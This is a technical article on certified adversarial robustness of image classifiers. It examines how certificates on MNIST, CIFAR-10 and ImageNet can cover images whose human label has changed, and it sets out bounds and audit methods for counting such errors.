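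The same pattern appeared for changes to a few pixels. L_0 is hard to train against directly, so the models were trained using the L_1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes. As the training radius rose from 5 to 10 to 15, accuracy under an attack on 25 pixels rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, while agreement with people on the label-changing L_0 digits fell.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) partially replicated this effect in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using new networks but the hand-altered digits and human labels that Tramèr and colleagues had published. They trained one MNIST network normally and then continued with PGD training at 0.3. Accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with the human labels on the altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unmodified digits fell only from 99.9%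 to 96.2%, so an ordinary test would reveal little of the damage.

### The certified classifier that failed

Adversarial training doesn't prove robustness, so none of these results concern a certificate. The classifier with 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4 does have one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained it with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval ranges with tighter linear bounds.

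For their largest network at this radius, they reported verified errors of 12.06% to 12.74%, depending on the training settings. Verified error is the share of test digits without a proof that the network gives the test label throughout the ball, so certified accuracy was between 87% and 88%. Under the strongest attack, 200-step PGD, the same networks failed on 9.47% to 10.39% of digits. By the usual standard, their robustness was therefore unresolved for only two or three percent of digits.

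Zhang and colleagues describe verified error as a "guaranteed upper bound of test error" under any perturbation in the ball. This is correct if a perturbed digit's true label is always the same as the original's.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the pre-trained network on all 100 digits that their program had altered at 0.4, including those that people still read as before. The network gave the original test label for 96, apparently better than the certificate guarantees, but agreed with people's reading of the altered digits on only 63. (The paper gives this figure as 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results section.) On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

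The 63% and 12% agreement rates depend more on the search than on the network. People changed their label for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-altered ones. A network that never changed its answer would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%, which are the reported figures. The better the search had been at finding digits that people relabel, the lower the same network's agreement rates would have been.

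For the same reason, the 63% is not comparable to the undefended network's 51%, which covers only the 37 digits with a new label. The published numbers imply that the certified network gave the new label on at most 4 of those 37 digits, or 11%, because it gave a label other than the original on only 4 of all 100 digits.

### Counting proven errors from two percentages

The earlier argument about overlapping groups of test inputs gives an auditor a lower limit on such failures without running the classifier. If c is the certified accuracy at some radius, and q is the share of test inputs for which someone has found a label-changing image within that radius, then a share of at least

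c + q − 1

of the inputs has both, and therefore a proven obstinate example.

For the certified MNIST classifier at 0.4, c is 0.87 and the hand-altered digits give q = 0.88, so c + q − 1 = 0.75. At least three quarters of the test digits should therefore have an image inside their certified ball that the network provably gets wrong. This number combines results from Zhang and colleagues and from Tramèr and colleagues, neither of whom computed it.

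The main uncertainty is in q, which is estimated from 44 successes out of 50. A 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.76 to 0.94, which puts the bound between 0.63 and 0.81. c is estimated from 10,000 test digits, so its sampling error is below one percentage point.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 digits are a random sample of the same test set and that the people's verdict is the true label. It does not assume that certificates and label changes are independent. Digits that are easy to alter may well be hard to certify, but the formula allows for the largest possible mismatch between the two groups. Any label changes the search missed would only raise the true figure.

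An auditor who has the network can run the verifier on the original versions of the altered digits to get a direct count instead of a bound and see which certificates are affected. The formula has the advantage of working with any published certified accuracy, including those of networks trained long after the images were made.

Recent work on MNIST mostly reports radii of 0.1 and 0.3. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reaches a certified accuracy of 93.98% at 0.3. The researcher changed 26% of digits by hand at this radius, so the bound is 0.94 + 0.26 − 1 = 0.20, or between 0.10 and 0.34 after allowing for the small sample. About a fifth of the test digits would then have a proven error inside the certified ball of a state-of-the-art network.

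The bound also limits how high certified accuracy can go without proven errors. If 26% of digits have a label-changing image within 0.3, a network with no proven errors can have a certified accuracy of at most 74% at that radius. All six methods that Melis and colleagues compare are above 93%, and the best and worst differ by 0.58 points. Progress on this benchmark now consists of small gains in a range where a higher score means more proven errors.

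Tramèr and colleagues report no search at a radius of 0.1, so q is unknown there. q may be close to zero, because new strokes at a brightness of 0.1 would be barely visible. But certified accuracy at 0.1 has reached 98.53%, so label changes for even 2% of the digits would prove some errors.

A single q for the whole test set can also hide differences between digits. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others and concluded that one radius may not suit all the data. An auditor with enough labels should estimate q separately for each class.

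### Mistakes that make an audit misleading

The class the program targets is not a reliable substitute for the labels from the human study. At L_infinity 0.3, people kept the original label or did not agree on a new one for about four fifths of the program's digits. Rauter and colleagues had ten people label 500 digits made with the same algorithm and concluded that the algorithm's own labels were not correct. Networks they retrained with those labels also did much worse than networks retrained with the human labels.

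Scoring against the old label causes the opposite error by hiding the problem. Standard robustness tests do this when they compare the prediction for every perturbed image with the original's test label. This method produces the certified network's 96% on the program's digits at 0.4. An audit therefore has to store a new human label for each perturbed image and report how often people changed the label separately from how often the classifier's prediction changed to match.

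Ambiguous images are harder to deal with. A digit that half the labellers read as a 4 and half as a 9 has no clear true label, so a network that keeps the old answer has not clearly made a mistake. If the auditor counts these images as label changes, q is too high. If the auditor drops them without saying so, readers can't tell how many there were. Publishing the results at two thresholds, with the number of images on which labellers reached no consensus, lets readers see how much the results depend on this choice.

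*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a later study of small colour photographs, shows another way to handle doubtful cases. Three people labelled 2,629 attacked images and the clean version of each, and marked their confidence in every answer as low or higher. Labels for the clean versions show which images were hard to label before the attack. The confidence marks separate a firm new label from a guess, which a forced choice among ten classes does not do. For digits, the labelling form should also let people answer that an image is not a digit.

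The wording of the question also matters. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people saw digits that had fooled a network and guessed which other digit the network had mistaken each one for. 89% of them picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. Earlier research had found that people still read such digits as the original, so people evidently notice traces of a second digit in an image that they would still label as the first. An auditor who asks "could this be a 5?" will therefore find more label changes than one who asks "which digit is this?", and only the second question matches the definition of the oracle.

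A ball can contain a label-changing image even when a search finds none. At 0.4, the program changed people's labels for 37% of digits, while a person with an image editor did so for 88%. Both sets of digits were drawn at random from the test set, so the program must have missed a label-changing image for about half of all digits. At 0.3, the two methods gave 21% and 26%, a difference well within sampling error. Both may have come close to the true share, or both may have missed many of the same cases.

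Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that attacks on networks can likewise miss adversarial inputs. Formal verification can determine whether any input in the ball changes a network's output, but it can't do this for human labels.

An audit may also search for changes that mislead a network instead of changes that alter the true label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, an early paper on attacks, reported a study in which 349 people looked at original and altered MNIST digits. One group of 203 still classified about 95% of the altered digits correctly. The attack could change up to 14.29% of an image's pixels, or about 112, whereas the label-changing digits described above needed a median of 25. Because the attack chose its pixels to mislead a network, the study shows that people tolerate those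 particular changes, but it did not test the worst change of the same size.

If an editor tries to change the labels of 50 random digits and fails on all of them, the editor's true success rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that editor, using the same tool and spending the same amount of time. The share of digits with a label-changing image somewhere in the certified ball could still be much higher, so a report of an unsuccessful search should state who searched, by what method and for how long.

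Combining different search methods makes missing a label-changing digit less likely. Another method is to attack a network that is already moderately robust and show people the results. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) argues from a simple model that attacks on ordinary networks exploit features with little bearing on the true label, while attacks on robust networks have to change the features that people rely on. This method needs no aligned training images, so it could also work for photographs, where the nearest image of another class is rarely a useful starting point.

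## Why over-robust classifiers pass ordinary tests

An over-robust classifier mislabels inputs that people can label easily, but these mistakes do not lower its test scores because both of the usual scores depend on the same test images and labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy treats the label of each test image as correct for the whole ball around it. A classifier can therefore ignore a feature that determines the true label and still score well, as long as another feature of the test images happens to indicate the same label.

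### Rounding every pixel

Jacobsen and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 and passes the result to an ordinary neural network. Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly, because nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, a network with rounded inputs classified 98.5% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network.

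Rounding also makes the network look robust. If every pixel of a digit is more than 0.3 away from the threshold, no L_infinity perturbation of 0.3 can change the rounded image, so the prediction is certified without analyzing the network. Most digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, which an attacker can push across the threshold. Even so, the rounded network classified 64% of digits correctly under many attacks at 0.3, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. The median perturbation that fooled the rounded network was 0.34, the same as for the leading adversarially trained network of the time.

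This robustness comes from discarding the grey levels, which carry almost no information in the test images. In an altered image, the grey levels may carry all the information, as in the digits where Binary-ABS erased the new strokes. The test set contains no such images, so neither score falls.

### Ignoring ten dimensions out of 500

For digits, nobody can calculate exactly where the classifier and the oracle disagree. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where this is possible. Each input is a point in a space of, for example, 500 dimensions, and lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. Its class is the sphere it lies on, so a perfect classifier only has to compare its distance from the origin with 1.15.

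Jacobsen and colleagues studied a slightly worse classifier, which computes the length from the first 490 coordinates and ignores the last ten. Its threshold, b, is halfway between the largest such partial length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones. The classifier's accuracy on a finite test set is nearly 100% because the last ten coordinates of a random point contribute only about 2% of its squared length, so the partial length is typically 0.99 on the inner sphere and 1.29 on the outer one. If b is 1.13, for example, the classifier mislabels an outer point only when those ten coordinates contribute more than 24% of the squared length, which practically never happens by chance.

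An attacker can make it happen on purpose, and the result depends on the starting sphere.

- From the outer sphere, the attacker shrinks the first 490 coordinates until the partial length drops below b, then stretches the last ten until the total length is 1.3 again. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the prediction is now "inner". This is a fickle example, at an L_2 distance of about 0.49 from a typical point if b is 1.13.
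- From the inner sphere, the attacker leaves the first 490 coordinates alone and stretches the last ten until the total length is 1.3. The true class is now "outer", but the prediction stays "inner" because nothing it depends on has changed. This is an obstinate example, at a distance of about 0.70.

Neither attack works from the inner sphere. The partial length of an inner point is never above 1, so the classifier is right everywhere there. Someone who tested only inner points, and only for changed predictions, would find nothing wrong.

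Certificates do not reveal the fault either. With b at 1.13, the prediction stays constant up to a distance of 0.14 from a typical inner point and 0.16 from a typical outer point. For the perfect classifier, both distances are 0.15. At a radius of 0.1, both classifiers would therefore have a certified accuracy of almost 100%, and every certificate would be correct, since the spheres are 0.3 apart. A certified radius is limited by the direction in which the prediction changes soonest, which here lies among the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses, so it carries no information about directions in which the prediction should change but never does.

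Jacobsen and colleagues built this flaw in by hand, but training can also produce it. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 90 hidden units on spheres in 100 dimensions, which leaves at least ten directions that cannot affect its output. After 64 million training points, its error rate on 100,000 random test points was below 0.01%. Yet moving an inner point to the outer sphere along the unused directions did not change the network's output.

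Tang and colleagues define a "missing feature" as a property that the oracle uses but the classifier does not. It is the counterpart of the unnecessary features described earlier, which cause fickle examples. They point out that an attack designed to find fickle examples exposes unnecessary features but cannot expose missing ones. They add that a defence which removes features to prevent fickle examples may make obstinate examples easier to find.

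A larger test set would not help much. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10^-14. They also trained a network in 500 dimensions that made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point.

### A feature that is too robust

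The spheres example shows how a classifier can miss a feature and still pass ordinary tests, but it does not explain why training for robustness should favour such a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues address this question with a small mathematical model in which each input has d + 2 features and a hidden value z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- x_1 is z/2, so it is always 0.5 or −0.5.
- x_2 equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
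- x_3 to x_(d+2) are independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle O(x) = sign(x_1) gives the true label. An L_infinity perturbation must have size at least 0.5 to change that label, and slightly more than 0.5 is enough for any input. The constant k controls how strongly the other features correlate with the label. At k = 100 the correlation is very weak, and x_2 matches the label 50.5% of the time.

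People who assemble a dataset usually leave out odd inputs and standardize the rest. The model represents this "sanitised" data by lowering k to 1 + alpha, where alpha is small. With alpha = 0.1, x_2 matches the label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%. The weak features x_3 to x_(d+2) also improve. Each is still nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum now matches the label 83% of the time, up from 54% at k = 100. The oracle is unchanged. A small share delta of the recorded labels is wrong.

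Lemma 7 of the paper concerns the classifier sign(x_2). Because x_2 is either 1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can alter its sign, so every input has a certificate at an L_infinity radius of 0.99. According to the lemma, accuracy under such perturbations is above 1 − alpha/2, which is 95% here. The proof does not account for the wrong labels, however, and if delta is 1%, the exact figure is 94.5%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input. Wherever the two agree, the attacker reverses the sign of x_1, which changes the true label but not the prediction.

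The table compares this classifier with the oracle's own rule for alpha = 0.1, ignoring wrong labels.

| Test | sign(x_1) | sign(x_2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on sanitised data | 100% | 95.5% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on the original inputs, k = 100 | 100% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with the oracle under the worst change up to 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

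The first three rows show the tests researchers normally run. A developer who aims for certified accuracy at 0.99 has to reject the perfect classifier for one that is hardly better than a coin toss on the original inputs. The tests in the last two rows would expose the mistake, but they require inputs that the dataset leaves out.

Lemma 6 describes the opposite fault. It states that the most accurate classifier on the sanitised data agrees with the oracle on at least a fraction 1 − delta of inputs, but on none once an attacker can change each feature by order 1/√d. The argument is that this classifier gives each weak feature a weight of order 1/√d. Shifting all d of them by a multiple of 1/√d then moves the weighted sum by a constant amount, which can be large enough to reverse the decision. The true label stays the same because x_1 has barely moved.

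The argument has a gap, because in the model as defined, the recorded label depends on the input only through x_1, so sign(x_1) is already the most accurate classifier. It gives the weak features no weight, and no perturbation below 0.5 can fool it. The mechanism does work for a classifier that relies on the weak features, for instance because x_1 is hard to learn, a variant that Tramèr and colleagues mention in a footnote. It also works if the weak features follow the recorded label and x_1 is unreliable. For example, if x_1 has the wrong sign in 1% of inputs and d is 10,000, the most accurate classifier uses every feature, and shifting each weak feature by about 0.05 reverses the classifier's decision on a typical input. Lemma 7 does not depend on this argument.

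Real digits have features like x_2. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. In general, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since people write digits at different sizes and with thick or thin pens. In MNIST, however, it predicts the class 8 fairly well, and it withstands L_infinity noise of 0.4 because few pixels start near the threshold. The network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4 is stronger evidence, because it could not score so well on new test digits unless MNIST contained features that predict the test label and survive changes large enough to alter the true label.

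### What the data must leave out

According to Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier can reach a low robust error at a radius beyond the label-change distance only if no two training points with different labels lie within that radius of each other. Otherwise, a classifier that gives the same correct answer throughout the ball around one point misclassifies the other.

A perfect score requires the stricter condition that the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap. At an L_infinity radius of 0.4, such images must be more than 0.8 apart. The closest such pair in the MNIST training set is 0.737 apart, according to Yang and colleagues, so no classifier can be perfect on the training set at this radius. But the average distance from a training digit to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.990, so conflicts are rare and a score close to 100% is possible.

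The data must also omit some inputs that the oracle can label. By definition of the label-change distance, the ball around each training point contains an input that people would put in another class. If the training set included that input with its correct label, an over-robust classifier could not fit both points. Tramèr and colleagues observe that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might contain none of their altered ones. Collecting more data in the same way would therefore not expose an over-robust classifier. Adding suitably varied data might, and a later section assesses that remedy.

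### Distances between images and distances between classes

Yang and colleagues draw a much more optimistic conclusion from the same distances. They call a dataset r-separated if images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that some classifier is then both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. They construct this classifier by assigning each input to the class with the closest member. If someone moves an image of class A by less than r, the result is less than r from class A and more than r from every other class, so the answer is still A.

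They then measured L_infinity distances in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
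| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after excluding a few faulty images, such as three Restricted ImageNet pictures that appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. Every remaining distance is more than twice the usual radius. They conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

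Each distance in the table is only an upper bound on a label-change distance, because the theorem's classes contain only inputs that the data distribution can produce. People might change their label at a much smaller distance, on an image that nobody has collected. Certificates at the usual radii would be safe if the true classes were as far apart as the classes in the table, but the theorem does not establish this.

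The theorem's classifier, built from the MNIST training digits, gives a constant answer within about 0.37 (half of 0.737) of each digit, so it has perfect robust accuracy on them at a radius of 0.3. But a person with an image editor changed the human label of 26% of test digits while staying within that radius. If training digits are equally easy to alter, the classifier is wrong somewhere within that radius for about a quarter of them. Its boundary is halfway between the nearest collected images of two classes, and there is no reason for the human boundary to be there too.

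Distances between samples can be large because the samples are sparse. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the closest two were 1.25 apart. By the same geometry, if similar samples were drawn from both spheres, the closest pair with one point on each sphere would be roughly 1.5 apart, about five times the true gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

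A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that sparseness matters for photographs as well. They gave the images random labels and remeasured the distances between differently labelled images. The smallest distances fell, for example from 0.212 to 0.125 between CIFAR-10 training images, which they take as evidence that the real classes are well separated. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest differently labelled one barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476, so most of that distance does not come from separation between the classes. On MNIST the average fell more, from 0.990 to 0.902.

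Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions but they measured only samples, so perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution would follow only if the samples represent it well. But even a complete sample would leave out some inputs that people can label, because the distribution itself omits them.

Separation rules out one argument for an unavoidable tradeoff, that the classes in the data overlap. It also shows that a classifier with both scores near 100% can exist for a given dataset. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by including the test images in training, which produced networks with 99.98% accuracy under attack on MNIST at 0.1 and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Their conclusion may well be right at such small radii, where the true label rarely if ever changes, but it does not carry over to larger ones. In the overly-robust features model,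 inputs with different true labels always differ by 1 in x_1, so the true classes do not overlap, yet sign(x_2) is still the wrong classifier.

The same caution applies to a later calculation for L_2 balls. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes the lowest robust error any classifier could have on a given set of images by checking which differently labelled images have overlapping balls. For the MNIST training set at a radius of 2, the lowest possible error is zero, while the best certified classifier on a public leaderboard had an error of 44%. For CIFAR-10 at the same radius, the figures are zero and 80%. The paper treats these gaps as room for better training methods. But if the true label changes inside a ball, a classifier should change its prediction there too, and this measure counts that change as an error. Such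 cases may account for some of the gap, and the training images alone cannot show how much.

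## Judging which radii are too large for photographs

Whether a certificate for a photograph covers images whose true label has changed depends on the dataset, the norm and the radius. On CIFAR-10, people label some images differently after changes within an L_infinity radius of 8/255, a standard choice for attacks and certificates. On ImageNet, the perturbations that researchers have shown to change the label are many times larger than the radii current methods certify. The problem is therefore less urgent there, but nobody has shown that those certificates exclude images whose label has changed.

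### Comparing radii across norms and image sizes

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often write radii as fractions of 255. An L_infinity radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps. An L_2 radius of 36/255 allows much less, even though the number is more than four times as large, because it limits the length of the whole perturbation, and changing a single value by 36 steps reaches that limit.

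Two conversions put the radii on a common scale. If an image has n colour values, each running from 0 to 1, then

largest L_2 length inside an L_infinity ball = radius × √n,

root mean square change per value = L_2 length / √n.

The root mean square change is how much each value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly over the image. It equals the L_2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, whose square root is 55.4, so an L_infinity radius of 8/255 allows an L_2 length of up to 1.74. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388, so the same L_2 length produces a root mean square change one-seventh as large. An L_2 radius of 1 comes to 4.6/255 per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7/255 on ImageNet, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store.

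The raw fractions can be misleading when radii are measured in different norms. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a network with a certified accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at an L_2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42. The network classifies only 21.0% of the images correctly under an L_infinity attack at 8/255, although 8/255 is the smaller fraction.

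### People relabel some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255

The best evidence at a standard radius comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues). Most of the paper is about how far adversarial training can go with more data and computing power. Its best network, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images, classifies 93.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 73.71% when they are attacked at radius 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) still gave this result as the record for robustness against attacks on CIFAR-10.

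The network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and the researchers checked whether people could still classify them. Three of the researchers labelled the attacked version of each image and then the clean one. The language model GPT-4 was a fourth rater and labelled the attacked versions. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule is lenient because a lucky guess can help an image pass, but 727 images still did not pass.

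Some of the 727 invalid images show no clear object. In about 284 of the 727 (39%, or 2.8% of the test set), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The researchers call these images "deceptive". Only deceptive images count towards the label-change distance.

The figure of 284 is rough. The human raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, and two of them made a majority. The validity rule is also based only on the attacked versions. With a clean accuracy of 93.68%, the network must have misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. Some of these are probably hard or wrongly labelled photographs, whose test labels people might reject even without the attack. A stricter count would include only images whose clean version people had labelled correctly.

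However, the attack lowered people's average accuracy by 25% compared with the clean versions of the same images, and each of the three did at least 21% worse.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would classify 90.46% of the whole attacked test set correctly. They assumed people would be right about all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and added the roughly 1,675 others that the average person labelled correctly. With GPT-4 in place of a person, the same calculation gives 85.31%.

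Nobody looked at the 7,371 images, so the assumption makes 90.46% an upper limit. If the attack changed the human label of some of them while the network kept its old answer, the estimate wrongly counts them as successes for both the human and the network. They would be obstinate examples, which a study of only a network's failures would miss.

The paper's scaling laws predict that the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack will level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the human estimate. The match suggests that invalid images may explain why the networks level off. But the human estimate depends on which images fooled one network, so the two figures could agree partly by chance.

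### Two more images, and an error worth avoiding

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes similar cases for a classifier that combines predictions at several image resolutions. Attacks within 8/255 made this classifier label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Fort showed both altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, and the audience agreed with the classifier's labels.

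In this informal demonstration, Fort picked two images on which the attack had worked and doesn't report how many people viewed them or how many gave each answer. Choosing from a short list also makes it easier for viewers to settle on the new class. The demonstration suggests that label changes at 8/255 are not specific to one network, but it can't show how common they are.

The note is mainly about a mistake that anyone searching for label changes could repeat. Other researchers had attacked the same defence in up to 20 rounds, each limited to 8/255. Their program measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total could grow to 160/255. An auditor who alters a photograph in several steps should therefore measure the final distance from the original before claiming that a certificate covers the result.

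### How a benchmark scores an image that people relabel

On a deceptive image, the network and the people switch to the same new class. The network is right according to the oracle, but the benchmark counts an error because it compares the answer with the original label. A network certified at 8/255 on the same photograph would keep the original label. The benchmark would count that answer as correct, although it would be wrong according to the oracle and the altered image would be an obstinate example.

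If all 284 deceptive images are genuine label changes, the scoring also limits a classifier that agrees with people on every image to 97.2% at this radius.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the photographs that AutoAttack can make invalid, which would stop networks from being marked wrong for giving the same label as people. On the remaining 9,273 photographs, their network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

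However, if a network still gives an image its old label after the true label has changed, removal only takes away the credit for that photograph and adds no penalty.

Removing a photograph can also discard a real failure. The invalid image is only one of many within 8/255 of the photograph, and another might fool the network without changing the human label. Which photographs are removed also depends on the network, because an attack on a different network would produce different perturbations. If every research group removed photographs based on attacks on its own network, their scores would no longer be comparable.

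For certified accuracy, the choice of photographs depends much less on the network, because any network that classifies a photograph correctly and has a certificate covering a label-changing image must misclassify that image. A benchmark for certificates could therefore keep a shared list of label-changing images and mark such a network's certificate as an error if it covers one, instead of dropping the photograph. The list should exclude images with no clear object, because they have no correct class.

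### Label changes on larger photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people on ImageNet photographs of animals, each with 150,528 colour values. They used neural networks to design the perturbations. In one experiment, the perturbations pushed the network's classification away from the original class. In another, they pushed it towards each of the eight other classes in turn. Online workers saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird, crab and insect.

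The most effective perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. In the first experiment, about 90% of the workers' answers no longer matched the original class at an L_2 size of 30. But a person who recognized nothing and guessed among nine categories would also miss the original class 89% of the time, so the images might simply have become unreadable.

The steered images are better evidence of a valid new label. At the same size, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. We can't calculate exactly how many images acquired a new majority label from this average, but we can calculate a minimum. An image without a majority for the new class contributes at most 50% to the average, so at least a fifth of the altered images must have had such a majority, even if their viewers were unanimous. This calculation ignores the study's correction for inattentive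 answers. The real share is probably higher, and a photograph has a label change within 30 if just one of its eight altered versions succeeds.

True labels are usually defined by unhurried judgement, but people in the first experiment saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. However, Gaziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little difference. The steering also worked on photographs from outside ImageNet. For pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the intended class 55% of the time.

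The results depended heavily on the search method. Perturbations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending a photograph with a random picture of the intended class did not work either, and people also tolerate random noise of this size. A researcher who had tried only these methods would have concluded that human labels are stable at a radius of 30.

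A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 20/255. For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of size 19, or about 12/255 per value.

### What current methods certify

Much recent progress on L_2 certificates comes from Lipschitz-bounded networks, which Brau and colleagues survey. No layer in these networks can lengthen a perturbation. If the input moves by an L_2 distance d, the list of class scores moves by at most d, and the winning score's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most √2 × d. Dividing the lead by √2 therefore gives a certified radius, so a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.42. This takes one run of the network, compared with thousands for randomized smoothing.

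*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. At an L_2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on ImageNet.

Smoothing is slower but does better on ImageNet. Current versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise and then classify the cleaned image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) compared several such classifiers in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. The best had a certified accuracy of 52.4% at a radius of 1, while LipNeXt reached 22.4%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also found that smoothing did better than an older Lipschitz network, by 56.1% to 35.0%, at a much smaller radius of 0.14.

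For L_infinity balls on CIFAR-10, the method of Melis and colleagues reaches a certified accuracy of 65.1% at radius 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. SortNet, a Lipschitz network, does better at 8/255, with 40.4%.

The table lists these results alongside the demonstrated label changes. The third column gives the root mean square change per value, or the maximum change for an L_infinity ball, in steps of 1/255.

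| Dataset | Radius or size | Steps per value | Certified accuracy | Demonstrated label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 0.14 (36/255) | 0.6 | 81.7% (Lipschitz) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 0.42 (108/255) | 1.9 | 55.8% (Lipschitz) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity, 2/255 (L_2 up to 0.43) | 2 | 65.1% (interval bounds in training) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 1 | 4.6 | 28.6% (smoothing) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity, 8/255 (L_2 up to 1.74) | 8 | 40.4% (Lipschitz) | about 284 test images, or 2.8% |
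| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 2 | 9.2 | 6.7% (smoothing) | the same 284 images |
| ImageNet | L_2, 0.14 (36/255) | 0.1 | 41.2% (Lipschitz) | – |
| ImageNet | L_2, 0.5 | 0.3 | 64.4% (smoothing) | – |
| ImageNet | L_2, 1 | 0.7 | 52.4% (smoothing) | – |
| ImageNet | L_2, 2 | 1.3 | 25.2% (smoothing) | – |
| ImageNet | L_2, 19 | 12 | – | one photograph, goldfinch to pineapple |
| ImageNet | L_2, 30 | 20 | – | intended new class in 60% of answers |

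The smoothing results come from different classifiers, because each radius favours a different amount of noise. The ImageNet classifier that reaches 52.4% at a radius of 1 certifies nothing at 2. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report new records on both datasets after training the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned badly. The smoothing figures in the table may therefore be somewhat behind the best available.

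Gaps of a few points between methods mean little. The variation between random seeds that Le and Cao found for digits also appeared on photographs of the surface of Mars, where the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. They used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less.

### Where certificates and label changes overlap

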